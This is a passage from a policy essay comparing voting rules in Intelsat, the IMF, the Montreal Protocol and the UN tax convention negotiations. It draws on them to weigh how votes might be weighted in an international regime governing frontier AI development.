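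Talks on the permanent agreement began in 1969 and took 27 months. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) gave day-to-day control to a Board of about twenty governors, plus up to five representing regional groups of small users. Each governor's votes depended on how much the members they represented used the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the total. The Board divided any excess equally among the other governors, which helped those with the fewest votes most.

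A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their voting weight. Suppose the United States held 40 per cent of the votes on a Board of twenty and voted no. The other governors' 60 per cent would fall short of two thirds, but any 17 of them could still pass the decision. To block it, the United States would need three other governors to vote no as well.

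Every state also had one vote in an Assembly, which decided by a two-thirds majority. In its *Memorandum for Mr. Leonard Marks* (1968), the White House's Office of Telecommunications Management had warned against a strong assembly, arguing that it might decide against the largest users, "particularly the United States", if votes were not weighted by use. The final agreement let the Assembly decide on amendments and recommend general policy, but left satellites, budgets and contracts to the Board.

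The United States retreated partly because it had promised in 1964 to negotiate permanent terms. But it had promised only that every member would have an opportunity to help determine general policy, which did not require it to give up its veto. It could also have kept the interim terms by refusing to ratify the new agreement. The agreement needed ratification by two thirds of the existing members, together holding two thirds of the quotas (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), and the others could not reach the quota threshold without the United States.

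In *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, Seavey (1985) asked Washburn, the chief American negotiator, why Comsat had compromised. Washburn said that its managers saw change as inevitable because membership was growing quickly, from 69 to 79 countries during the talks. They also expected American use of the satellites to grow more slowly than other countries' use, which would reduce the American share of the votes anyway. By the 1980s that share was about a quarter, far below the cap. Washburn was defending his own agreement fourteen years later, and he recalled that Comsat's chairman during much of the negotiation had seen it as a loss. But his explanation makes sense, because a state gives up little by accepting a cap it expects to fall below.

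Timing probably mattered as well. Forethought argues that the United States cared most about a few early choices, especially the type of satellite, and had made them before it gave up control. Comsat also stayed on as manager under contract for six more years. The conference approved the permanent agreement by 73 votes to none, with 4 abstentions, according to President Nixon's remarks in The American Presidency Project.

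The United States kept one strong source of power outside the voting rules, because Western countries needed American rockets to launch a separate satellite system. The 1968 memorandum recommended refusing launches that would undermine Intelsat, but Washington later offered Europe a more generous rule. According to a US State Department record of talks with the Belgian minister Théo Lefèvre, the United States would provide a launch if Intelsat made no finding against the proposed satellite, even if the American representative had voted for one. Washington was therefore willing to follow a vote it had lost, although losing meant only that it would have to sell a launch to an ally.

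In the 1980s, the US government approved American companies' satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat. Intelsat could find that a separate system would do it serious economic harm, but the finding was only a recommendation. Washburn told Seavey that the United States could legally go ahead but would be "thumbing its nose" at nearly every other country. The United States formally remained a member while letting its companies operate outside the organisation. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after undersea cables had taken much of its business and the end of the Cold War had removed one of Washington's original reasons for supporting it.

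### Quotas and the 85 per cent rule

Each IMF member has a quota, which determines how much money it pays in, how much it can normally borrow and most of its votes. Governments negotiate these quotas, guided by a formula in which economic output counts for 50 per cent, trade and other international payments for 30, the variability of those flows for 15, and currency reserves for 5. A final adjustment slightly reduces the differences between large and small economies.

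An IMF member gets one vote for every 100,000 of its quota, which is measured in special drawing rights, a unit based on five major currencies. The 191 members also share equally in a pool of basic votes, about 5.5 per cent of the total, which gives each of them roughly 1,450. Tuvalu's quota gives it only 25 votes, so nearly all its voting power comes from the pool. The United States has about 830,000 quota votes, so the basic votes add almost nothing to its total.

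The United States now holds about 16.5 per cent of all votes in the IMF, and China about 6.1. Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, but changes to quotas and to the treaty need 85 per cent of all votes, so any member or group with more than 15 per cent can block them. The United States can do this alone, but China cannot. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together hold about 14 per cent, just short of a veto, while the members of the European Union hold about a quarter and could block a change if they all voted together.

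In the 1940s the United States had about a third of the votes in the IMF, and changing quotas required 80 per cent. As the American share fell towards 20 per cent, the members raised the requirement to 85 per cent, in an amendment that took effect in 1978. This preserved the American veto even as other countries gained votes. They could accept this partly because the veto did not cover ordinary loans, whereas the early Intelsat veto covered routine budgets and contracts.

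### A delayed reform and a new bank

In December 2010 the Fund's members approved a reform that would double total quotas and raise China's voting share from under 4 per cent to about 6. The American share would fall by only a fraction of a percentage point, so the United States would keep its veto. But the reform needed the consent of the US Congress, where many Republicans objected to the Fund's large loans in Europe and the cost of supporting them. Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect the following month.

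President Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in October 2013, during this delay. The Obama administration stayed out and discouraged its allies from joining, but Britain announced in March 2015 that it would apply, and Germany, France and Italy soon followed. The bank opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members. Neither the United States nor Japan has joined.

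China holds about 26.5 per cent of the new bank's votes. Major decisions, such as amending its charter or electing its president, need three quarters of the votes, so China's share is large enough to block them alone, as the United States' share is at the IMF. Rich countries have accepted small shares under this rule. Forethought puts Britain's at around 3 per cent and the Netherlands' at around 1 per cent.

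The new bank was another kind of exit, because China stayed in the IMF but built an alternative that it could control. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said in 2015 that Congress had helped cause this by holding up the reform. He was probably partly right, but the connection is loose. The bank finances roads, power lines and other projects, so it competes more with the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank than with the IMF. China also had a small share in the Asian Development Bank, less than half of Japan's or America's. China had other reasons to create a bank, including finding work for its construction companies and a use for its large reserves.

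The gap has since grown. The Fund's own formula would give China roughly twice its present quota. In December 2023 the members approved a 50 per cent increase in every member's quota, which left their shares unchanged. Even this needed consent from members with 85 per cent of the quotas, and so from the United States. The increase had not taken effect by the end of 2025. In January 2026 Forethought described changes in voting shares as blocked by the 85 per cent rule. The next general review is due by December 2028.

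The United States could let China's share of the votes grow a great deal without losing its veto. If China's share rose to 12.2 per cent and every other member's shrank in proportion, the American share would be about 15.4 per cent. It would fall to 15 per cent only when China's reached about 14.6 per cent. But India and other growing economies also want larger shares, which would have to come from other members. A realignment that fully followed the formula would probably end the American veto, but the United States can use that veto to block it.

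### Staying in the Fund and the World Bank

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of American membership in all international organisations. Leaving the Fund was a real possibility, since Project 2025, a conservative plan for his second term, had recommended withdrawing from the IMF and the World Bank. In January 2026 he decided to leave 66 organisations, but neither of these was among them.

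The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had explained the administration's position in April 2025. "America First does not mean America alone", he told a meeting of bankers in Washington. He said the two institutions had enduring value and that the United States wanted to expand its leadership in them. He also said that the Fund spent too much time on climate change, gender and social issues and should pay more attention to countries with large trade surpluses, and that the World Bank should stop lending to China.

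Bessent's reasons fit the idea that a state stays where it has influence, but they don't show how much the veto itself matters. The United States also benefits when the Fund helps countries it supports, such as Argentina, which received a $20 billion programme that same month. An American also leads the World Bank by custom. A US government can value these benefits without caring much about the 85 per cent rule, and the rule would not stop it from leaving if it decided that the Fund's loans harmed American interests.

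### What could determine votes on AI

Both organisations weight votes by a measurable quantity that also carries a financial obligation. Heavy users of Intelsat supplied more of its capital, and states with larger IMF quotas must make more money available to the Fund. Both can also withhold their main service from a state that refuses to pay. A threshold regime for AI would find it harder to exclude such states from its benefits, because a halt that made the world safer would protect outsiders too.

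Forethought's 2025 study *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* is one of several proposals for a joint AI project that borrow from Intelsat, but it leaves open what voting weights should depend on. The table shows how much that choice matters by applying the Fund's 85 per cent rule to three possible measures. The figures for computing power come from a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which covered only the large AI clusters the group could identify.

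| Basis for votes | United States | China | States that could block a decision alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power | about 75% | about 15% | United States, and perhaps China |
| Economic output | about 26% | about 17% | United States and China |
| Population | about 4% | about 17% | China and India |

Computing power is the closest of these measures to what a threshold would restrict, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how dangerous a model is. But weighting votes by computing power would let the United States alone pass any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. It also doesn't settle which state would get the votes for an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. And it would reward states for building more of what the regime may need to limit, a problem that weighting votes by telephone traffic never had.

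Intelsat's cap would soften this result. In a body of sixty states, the United States would be limited to 40 per cent of the votes, and its other 35 points would be divided equally among the other 59 members, at about 0.6 points each. The United States could still block any decision that needed two thirds of the votes. If the regime also copied the rule that all members but three could decide regardless of weight, 57 states could impose a halt on both builders, the United States and China. The two could prevent this with the support of two more states, which they could surely find.

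If votes followed what a country's companies spend on AI, the United States would again dominate. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment there at $109 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times the Chinese figure, though this leaves out much of what the Chinese state spends. If votes instead followed contributions to the regime, as at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, Japan, Germany or Saudi Arabia could acquire a large share without building a frontier model. Poor countries would have few votes under either rule unless the treaty gave them basic votes, and setting those at the Fund's level of 5.5 per cent of all votes would change few results.

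Exposure to harm has the best moral claim as a basis for weighting votes, since people in every country could suffer from a system that nobody controls. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can say whether Kenya is more exposed than Canada, and every government would have a reason to exaggerate. Population is a crude substitute that treats each person's risk as equal. It would give India a veto and leave the United States with about the same voting power as Indonesia, which no American government is likely to accept.

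If votes were weighted by economic output, each of the two builders would have a veto and no other single state would, although the European Union could also block decisions if its members voted together. Economic output doesn't specifically measure a state's stake in AI, but governments already calculate it and are used to arguing about it. For the builders, this weighting would differ little from a veto written into the treaty, but it would give other states shares that could grow, provided the members updated them.

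The United States and China have also accepted small weights when another rule protected them. At ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, each has 9.1 per cent of the votes because each pays an equal part of the costs, while the European Union has 45.6 per cent. But Forethought notes that decisions on the budget, new members and many other important matters require unanimity. Either country can therefore block these decisions despite its small share of the votes. Neither has accepted such a small share in a body that could order its companies to stop work.

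## The ozone treaty: binding limits changed by a double majority

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 comes closer to such a body. It limits its members' production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A large enough majority can tighten those limits, and the new limits bind every member, including those that voted no. The United States and China both belong, and neither has a veto.

The best known of these chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. Scientists warned in the early 1970s that CFCs could destroy ozone, but nobody had proved that they were doing so when governments began to negotiate. In 1985 governments signed a convention that required only research and cooperation. The Protocol added limits two years later and took effect in January 1989. Its 198 parties now include every UN member.

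### Adjustments and amendments

An adjustment changes the size or timing of the limits on a chemical the treaty already lists. Any other change, such as one to the list itself, requires an amendment.

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Can change | How much of a listed chemical members may make or use, and by when | Anything else, including the list |
| Binds | Every party | Only parties that ratify it |
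| Takes effect | Normally six months after official notice | After enough parties ratify it |

The original text, reprinted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), sets out the procedure for adjustments. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. The secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus and vote only as a last resort. No party may attach a reservation to the treaty, so an outvoted state cannot opt out.

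The parties have used this power to make large changes. In 1987 they agreed that industrial countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the date to 1996. DeSombre (2000) finds in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that many of the most dramatic cuts came through adjustments rather than amendments, and calls it astonishing that so few scholars had written about them.

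Surprisingly, the United States accepted this procedure. In 1982 President Reagan had rejected the seabed treaty partly because amendments could bind the United States without the Senate's consent. Five years later his administration signed the ozone treaty, which let other states tighten limits on American companies without that consent, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0. The government's analysis had found that the benefits to Americans, mostly skin cancers avoided, would be many times the costs. In the inequality from the opening section, the benefit of membership (B) was very large and the loss from being outvoted (L) was small.

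American courts may also weaken the obligation. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a decision by the treaty's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, and held that the decision was not law in the United States. The parties' decision was not an adjustment, but the judges' concern about an international body making American law without Congress could apply to adjustments too.

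### From a consumption test to two majorities

Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed two thirds of the votes cast, and the states in favour had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The United States and the European Community each used very roughly 30 per cent of the world's CFCs, so they could block an adjustment together but not alone.

The 1987 text gave extra protection to the planned halving of CFCs by making it automatic unless two thirds of the votes, representing two thirds of consumption, went against it. Governments that wanted to cancel the cut therefore needed a supermajority, whereas in most organisations those that want a stricter rule need one.

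Developing countries wanted more say. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*, from March 1990, contains two drafts of a new voting rule. One kept the consumption test and added approval by two thirds of the developing countries. The other deleted the consumption test, which would have left a two-thirds vote of all parties. In London that June, the parties chose a rule between the two. The London Amendment, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), removes the consumption test but requires the two thirds to include "a majority of the Parties operating under paragraph 1 of Article 5" and a majority of the other parties. Article 5 covers developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person.

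Developing countries gained because the old test had given the most weight to the states that had done the most damage. The industrial countries gave up an advantage that would not have lasted, because they were about to cut their consumption to almost nothing while developing countries had ten more years to do the same. Under the old test, China and India would in time have accounted for much of the remaining consumption, perhaps enough to block any adjustment. The new rule gave the industrial countries a collective veto that did not depend on how much they consumed.

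The largest consumers lost individual power. DeSombre notes that the change made it easier for the parties to act without some important states. The United States, like Iceland, now has one vote in a group of about fifty.

Suppose, in round numbers, that 150 developing and 50 industrial countries vote. An adjustment needs 134 votes in total, including at least 76 from developing countries and 26 from industrial ones. If 25 industrial countries refuse, the adjustment fails even if the other 175 states support it.

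At these numbers, requiring a separate majority of developing countries adds nothing, because any 67 of them can already keep a proposal from reaching two thirds. The requirement was more useful in 1990, when the two groups were about the same size. With 30 countries in each group, the industrial countries could have reached two thirds with the votes of ten developing countries and bound the other twenty, whereas the new rule required the votes of sixteen.

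An AI treaty might put the two frontier states, the United States and China, in one group and all other states in the other. If both frontier states voted, a change would need both their votes to win a majority of their group, so each would have a veto, which it would not have in a seabed-style chamber. But the ozone rule counts only votes cast, so if China stayed away, the American vote alone would be a majority of the frontier group.

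### Counting money as well as members

The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, uses a double majority when its council cannot reach consensus. A decision then needs the support of members representing 60 per cent of the participating countries and 60 per cent of total contributions. Donors of more than 40 per cent of the money can therefore block a decision, as can members representing more than 40 per cent of the countries.

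The ozone treaty gives every industrial country an equal vote, but the Facility gives more weight to those that pay more. Weighting votes this way suits a fund, since donors can stop contributing.

### Money, time and trade

Voting rights alone would not have brought in most developing countries. Few had done much to cause ozone depletion, and they cared more about cheap refrigeration than about ozone. China and India had stayed out of the original agreement. The parties changed the terms of membership in three ways, each altering a different part of the inequality.

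The first was money from the Multilateral Fund, which the London Amendment created. Industrial countries contribute to the fund according to the UN's scale for sharing costs, and it pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense of switching to other chemicals and equipment. The money raised B for developing countries.

The United States at first opposed any such fund. Gallagher (1991), in a law journal article on the 1990 changes, attributes this mainly to fear of setting a precedent for more expensive environmental problems. The parties eventually agreed on $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if countries such as India and China joined. China joined in June 1991, which added $40 million. In 2023 the parties approved almost $1 billion for three years, the largest amount so far.

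An Executive Committee of seven donors and seven recipients controls the spending. If the committee cannot agree, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority of each group. Seven donors and three recipients would have the two thirds, but the decision would still fail without a fourth recipient. Recipients likewise cannot spend the money without at least four donors.

Developing countries also won a link between payment and compliance. If one cannot meet its limits because the promised money or technology has not arrived, it can notify the secretariat, and the other parties may not begin non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have met to consider the matter. This gives a poor country bargaining power after it joins.

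The second change, already in the 1987 text, gave developing countries more time. They could delay each set of cuts by ten years, as long as their consumption stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. This reduced L, since a country outvoted on a faster phase-out would still have a decade to prepare.

The third was a limit on trade, which reduced the value of staying out (X). From 1990 members had to ban imports of the original chemicals from outsiders, and from 1993 exports to them. The treaty also planned bans on outsiders' products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country with a small chemical industry risked losing both its supplies and its export markets.

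Gallagher points out that a member could object to the list of banned products and go on importing them, and that the bans might conflict with world trade rules. The parties could also exempt a state that had not joined from the bans if it met the same limits as members and reported its data, so the penalty depended on what a state did rather than on whether it had signed.

The trade limits also put pressure on members to accept amendments. The treaty treats a member that has not accepted the controls on a chemical as an outsider for trade in that chemical. A state can refuse an amendment, but it may then be unable to buy or sell the chemicals the amendment controls.

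Nobody can say how much each measure contributed, because nearly every country faced all three at once. China did not join until the Fund existed, which suggests that the trade limits alone would not have persuaded a large country that could make its own chemicals.

### A vote that nobody has taken

The parties have adopted adjustments repeatedly since 1990, always by consensus, and have never used the double majority to pass one over a minority's objections. They came close to a vote in July 2026, but it was about a committee seat.

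The seat was on the ten-member Implementation Committee, which examines possible breaches. In November 2025 Czechia nominated itself after the Eastern European group failed to agree on a candidate, and Russia objected. The argument lasted past midnight. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), the parties agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting the following year. They left the seat open for eight months rather than vote. At the meeting, in Bangkok, delegates "breathed a sigh of relief" at avoiding what the Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026) called an unprecedented vote.

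A voting rule can affect a negotiation even when no vote is held, because a state that expects to lose has a reason to accept a compromise first. "The only reason consensus works is because there is a threat of a vote", a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law told Sentient Media. In the UN's climate talks, by contrast, governments never adopted a general voting rule, and any determined objector can hold up a decision.

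Governments that expect to be outvoted seem to agree that the threat of a vote matters. At one round of the UN talks on plastic pollution, Saudi Arabia refused to go on until the others marked the two-thirds voting rule as disputed. Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* reports that delegates spent two of their five days arguing about the rule, which they never used.

The threat of a vote is weaker when the majority needs the minority to cooperate afterwards. In the late 2000s, some governments proposed extending the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals but strongly warm the climate. This required an amendment. Opponents argued that climate change was outside the treaty's mandate, and the parties still had not agreed in 2012 (IISD 2012). A successful vote would have bound only the states that later ratified the amendment, so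 supporters kept negotiating until they reached consensus in Kigali in 2016. By November 2025, 169 parties had ratified it.

Consensus also gives large members more influence than their single vote would. At the November 2025 meeting, the treaty's scientists estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of unexplained emissions of one potent HFC came from eastern China. One delegation wanted to request more detail about that region, but after strong disagreement, the final decision left the region out.

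North Korea had less influence. At the same meeting, the parties suspended its trade in a group of ozone-depleting chemicals after it had repeatedly exceeded its limits. This was the first such suspension under the treaty. North Korea had no delegation in the room, and no one else spoke up for it.

This record shows that powerful states will join a regime in which others could outvote them. It is much weaker evidence that they would obey after losing, because neither the United States nor China has ever lost a vote on a chemical.

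### The United States in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has treated the ozone treaty differently from the UN's work on AI. In November 2025 the American delegation joined Norway in proposing a review of ways to run the treaty's meetings more efficiently. Some delegates suspected the aim was to cut costs, but the parties accepted a revised version of the proposal. They also approved the United States as a member of the Fund's Executive Committee for 2026. The ozone treaty was not among the 66 organisations that President Trump decided in January 2026 to leave.

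American companies are one likely reason. American chemical and air-conditioning manufacturers supported the law to reduce HFCs that Trump signed in December 2020, during his first term. The Senate then ratified the Kigali amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with support from both parties. The second Trump administration's support has limits, since in 2025 it proposed to relax some domestic deadlines for HFCs. But the companies that hold patents on newer refrigerants gain when other countries have to switch, which would give the United States a reason to stay in the treaty under almost any voting rule.

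### Were substitutes already cheap?

DeSombre shows that companies did not already have cheap substitutes for CFCs when the ozone treaty set its limits. Sceptics often dismiss the treaty as an easy case because they believe companies had such substitutes and so supported the limits. DuPont, the largest American producer, stopped looking for most CFC substitutes around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when international limits looked likely. That year an industry group concluded that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future. Many of the eventual substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced.

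Companies developed substitutes for CFCs partly because the treaty guaranteed customers for them. The United States also introduced a tax in 1990 that started at $1.37 a pound for the main CFCs and reached $5.35 by 1995. This removed much of the CFCs' price advantage.

The point about industry support is stronger. DuPont and the main industry group called for international limits during the negotiations. They expected strict American rules in any case and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. They could also hope to sell the replacements. Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that corporate decisions about technology both shaped the rules and responded to them. If DuPont had expected to lose the refrigerant business altogether, it would probably have fought much harder, and the American government might have listened.

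### What remains when the technology is the prize

People used CFCs to keep food cold and to clean circuit boards, and other chemicals could do both. Governments and companies want frontier AI for its abilities, so if a threshold forbids any system that can do a month of a researcher's work on its own, no lawful substitute can do that work. A company might still profit from a safer product when the danger can be removed separately, for example if a developer can remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons and leave most of its other abilities intact. Limits that target such dangers resemble the ozone limits much more than a general halt does.

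Grace periods would be harder to copy in an AI treaty. Damage to the ozone layer builds up with each tonne of chemicals emitted, so a small country that switched ten years late did little harm. A single AI system beyond a dangerous threshold might do all the harm that an AI treaty was meant to prevent, whichever country built it.

A fund could still attract non-frontier states, many of which have asked at the UN for money, training and access to AI. It would do less to keep the states building frontier AI in the agreement. Under the ozone treaty, rich countries paid poorer ones to give up chemicals they had barely begun to use. Under an AI halt, the two states with the most to give up would also be among those most able to pay, and a fund of a few billion dollars would not compensate them for losing a strategic lead.

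How well trade limits work depends on which states have already joined. The ozone treaty could not take effect until states with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the members applying its trade bans always accounted for most of the market. An AI regime that included the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan could deny outsiders most advanced chips and the machines that make them. If the United States stayed out, the other members would have to impose those limits on a country whose companies design most of the chips and whose market they need.

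The adjustment procedure could carry over to AI most easily, because it lets states agree once on what a treaty covers and then vote only on how strict to be. But a government that accepted limits on CFCs knew that the worst result was zero production of a familiar product. An AI treaty could limit the possible loss by capping how far one vote may move a threshold, say by no more than half. It would also need a faster timetable. The ozone treaty requires six months' notice of a proposal and another six months before a change takes effect. In that year, a company could finish the training run that the vote was supposed to stop.

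## The United Nations tax convention: a walkout on the first day

The United States has stayed in the ozone treaty although other members could outvote it. But it left the United Nations talks on a tax convention on their first afternoon, 3 February 2025, three days before the other governments chose a voting rule. The European Union had warned that it might leave over majority voting, but stayed after losing the vote on the rule.

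### From the OECD to the General Assembly

For decades, governments have written most international tax rules at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly rich member states. Under the traditional rules, a country can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has an office, factory or other physical presence there. As Bajpai notes in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (2026), a company can now earn a great deal from a country's customers without a physical presence there.

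The OECD invited other countries into its talks, and in 2021 more than 135 of them agreed on two reforms. One would let the countries where customers live tax part of the largest companies' profits. The other was a minimum tax of 15 per cent. Kenya and Nigeria refused to sign. Both had reason to expect little from the first reform, which covered only companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and reallocated a quarter of their profit above 10 per cent of revenue.

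Suppose a company makes a profit of €30 billion on revenue of €100 billion. Its profit above 10 per cent of revenue is €20 billion, and its customers' countries would share the right to tax a quarter of that, €5 billion. A country with 1 per cent of the sales could tax €50 million, and at a rate of 30 per cent it would collect €15 million. In return, it would have to give up its own taxes on digital services.

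The first reform also gave the United States an implicit veto. Its treaty, published in 2023, needed ratification by at least 30 states that together held 600 of 999 points. The United States had 486, which left the other states with 513, too few to bring the treaty into force. The treaty has never taken effect.

African governments had a lot of revenue at stake. A panel under Thabo Mbeki, the former South African president, estimated in 2015 that illicit financial flows, which include tax evasion, cost the continent more than $50 billion a year. Bajpai also cites the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, which puts the yearly cost of tax abuse at $433 billion for rich countries and $47 billion for poorer ones. These losses equal 9 per cent of the rich countries' health budgets and about half of what the poorer countries spend on public health.

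In 2022 Nigeria, on behalf of Africa's 54 states, took the question to the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote. In November 2024 the Assembly's Second Committee approved terms for negotiating a framework convention and two protocols by 2027. The vote was 125 to 9, with 46 abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Organizational Session for the Intergovernmental Negotiations for the UN Framework Convention* (2025). The United States, Britain, Japan and Canada voted no, and the European Union abstained.

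### The American statement

The new negotiating committee, chaired by Ramy Youssef of Egypt, held its first session in New York from 3 to 6 February 2025. The American delegation did not speak until the start of the afternoon, when Jonathan Shrier delivered its *Statement at the Session for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2025). He called the convention's goals "inconsistent with U.S. priorities" and an "unwelcome overreach". He predicted that the convention would hamper governments' ability to set tax policies in the interest of their citizens, businesses and workers, and objected that decision-making had moved "away from consensus".

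Shrier said the United States would take no further part and would oppose the outcome, and he invited other countries to join it in opposition. ICIJ's *Trump pulled the US out of global tax agreements and negotiations*, a report by a network of investigative journalists, adds that the delegation had already tried to persuade others to walk out, but it left alone.

### Consensus, two thirds or three fifths

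The remaining governments spent much of the session arguing about how to make decisions. The European Union wanted consensus. The African states preferred a simple majority, because they had only three years and feared a few opponents would use up the time. China asked for common ground between the "two extremes", and India also wanted a middle course.

On Tuesday, Norway and Mexico proposed that the committee first seek consensus and, if that failed, decide all matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Canada, Australia and Singapore welcomed the idea, and Tax Justice Network Africa's *Updates from the Organizational Session of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2025) lists China among its supporters. The African states answered with their own draft decision, which required a three-fifths majority for the protocols and left everything else to the Assembly's ordinary rules.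 On Thursday, Youssef offered a compromise that kept the structure of the African text but raised the majority for the protocols to two thirds.

| Proposal | To pass a protocol, if 140 states vote yes or no | To pass the convention |
|---|---|---|
| France, Italy, Malta, Czechia and Britain | Consensus | Consensus |
| Norway and Mexico | 94 votes (two thirds) | 94 votes (two thirds) |
| African states | 84 votes (three fifths) | 71 votes (simple majority) |
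| Chair's compromise, adopted | 94 votes (two thirds) | 71 votes (simple majority) |

France, also speaking for Italy, Malta, Czechia and Britain, then moved an amendment to replace the voting clauses with consensus. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *(7th meeting) Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2025), the French delegate argued that consensus differs from unanimity and need not let a single state paralyse the work. But in the UN's climate talks, which also have no vote to fall back on, a determined objector can hold up a decision.

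Ghana, speaking for the African Group, replied that the amendment would keep developing countries "at the periphery", and called for a vote. The amendment lost by 98 votes to 42, with 10 abstentions. Most of the 42 were EU members, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand also voted for it. The committee then adopted the chair's text without objection, although Japan and Israel later dissociated themselves from it.

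The 98 were 70 per cent of the 140 votes cast, so the same coalition could also pass a protocol, which needs two-thirds, with four votes to spare. If five of its members changed sides, it would fall one vote short. The richer states therefore cannot block a protocol on their own, but they have good reason to court a handful of developing countries.

### What the adopted text requires

The text that the committee adopted, United Nations' *Draft decision submitted by the Chair* (2025), requires two thirds only for "matters of substance relating to a protocol", although the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's introduction gives that threshold for all matters of substance. For other decisions, the text refers to rule 161 of the United Nations' *Rules of procedure*, which applies the rules for the Assembly's committees to a body like this one unless the body decides otherwise. Those committees decide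 by a majority of members present and voting, so the convention needs only a simple majority if consensus fails. A simple majority also settles any dispute over whether a question is one of substance.

Canada's delegate read the text the same way and saw no reason for the convention to have a lower voting threshold than its protocols. The arrangement is odd, since the convention is what the delegate called the "gateway" to everything else. It probably came from the bargaining rather than from any theory of voting.

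The rule covers only the negotiation of the texts that the committee sends to the General Assembly in 2027, and no government will have to ratify them. An outvoted state may dislike the resulting treaty, but unlike the vote in the opening example, this vote imposes no new duty on it.

### Whether the voting rule drove the United States out

The United States left on Monday and the committee chose its voting rule on Thursday, so the rule cannot have caused the walkout directly. But the Americans could anticipate it, because majority voting was the Assembly's default and they had already lost several votes on the tax process. Shrier did complain about majority voting, but he put his objection to the convention's goals first.

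The United States had already rejected a tax deal that its own officials helped to negotiate at the OECD under a consensus rule. Two weeks before the walkout, on his first day back in office, President Trump declared that the deal had "no force or effect in the United States". An administration that expects to lose from any global tax agreement will leave even if nobody can outvote it.

A consensus rule might still have kept the American delegation in the talks, because it could have blocked the text by staying. Tove Maria Ryding of Eurodad, a network of European campaign groups, made this point the day after the walkout in the network's *United States walks out of UN Tax Convention process* (2025), arguing that under majority rules the United States could stay or go but could not stop the others. For supporters of the convention, an American delegation that stayed only to obstruct would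 have been worse than none.

The European Union offers a better test of whether majority voting causes exit. *Negotiating the UN Framework Convention* (Obuoforibo, 2025) traces how the EU's language hardened during 2024. That November the EU warned that its engagement "must not be taken for granted", said it had not ruled out withdrawing, and said it would not accept simple majority voting under any circumstances. Three months later, simple majority voting was adopted for the convention, and the EU stayed. Japan had said it would reassess its participation, but Japan and Israel were still arguing over the text in December 2026.

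These governments have given up little by staying, because they can still refuse to ratify. Their conduct suggests that rich states will negotiate under a rule they have called unacceptable, but not that they would join a treaty whose members could later impose new taxes or duties on them by majority vote.

### The talks since the walkout

The committee had held five sessions by August 2026, and a sixth opened in Nairobi on 30 November. Three more are due in 2027, before the final texts go to the General Assembly that September. The committee's drafters published a full first draft of the convention in July 2026 and a revised one on 16 November. *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*, from the Center for Economic and Social Rights, finds that the revision meets some governments' demands but leaves several of the most important questions open.

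The hardest of these is who may tax what. In January 2026 the United Nations' *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026) gave "a right to tax" to countries where markets are located or revenues arise. Earlier wording would also have obliged governments to renegotiate tax treaties that conflicted with the article. By July that obligation had been removed, and the article said more loosely that taxing rights should reflect each country's "real economic contribution", whether or not a company was physically present there.

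Germany welcomed the deletion, according to Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026). Zambia, speaking for the African Group, said that without the obligation to renegotiate, the article no longer committed anyone to anything. So the richer states have kept real influence over the text without a veto, presumably because the other states want them to ratify the convention.

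The European Union wants the convention to complement the OECD's rules rather than replace them. Germany called the July draft's opening articles unacceptable, partly because later articles contained binding obligations without enough legal detail. Kenya replied that governments were meeting because the existing rules were neither inclusive nor fair.

India often sides with the African states but guards its own freedom to set taxes. In August it opposed moving the convention's objectives into the preamble, where they would carry less legal weight. In Nairobi it proposed a definition of harmful tax practices that drew support from several regions. China has been more cautious. At the first session it supported a UN role in coordinating taxes but stressed that countries must accept and apply the rules. It also favoured tax disputes as a "more neutral" subject for the second protocol. China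 has large multinationals, which may explain some of its caution.

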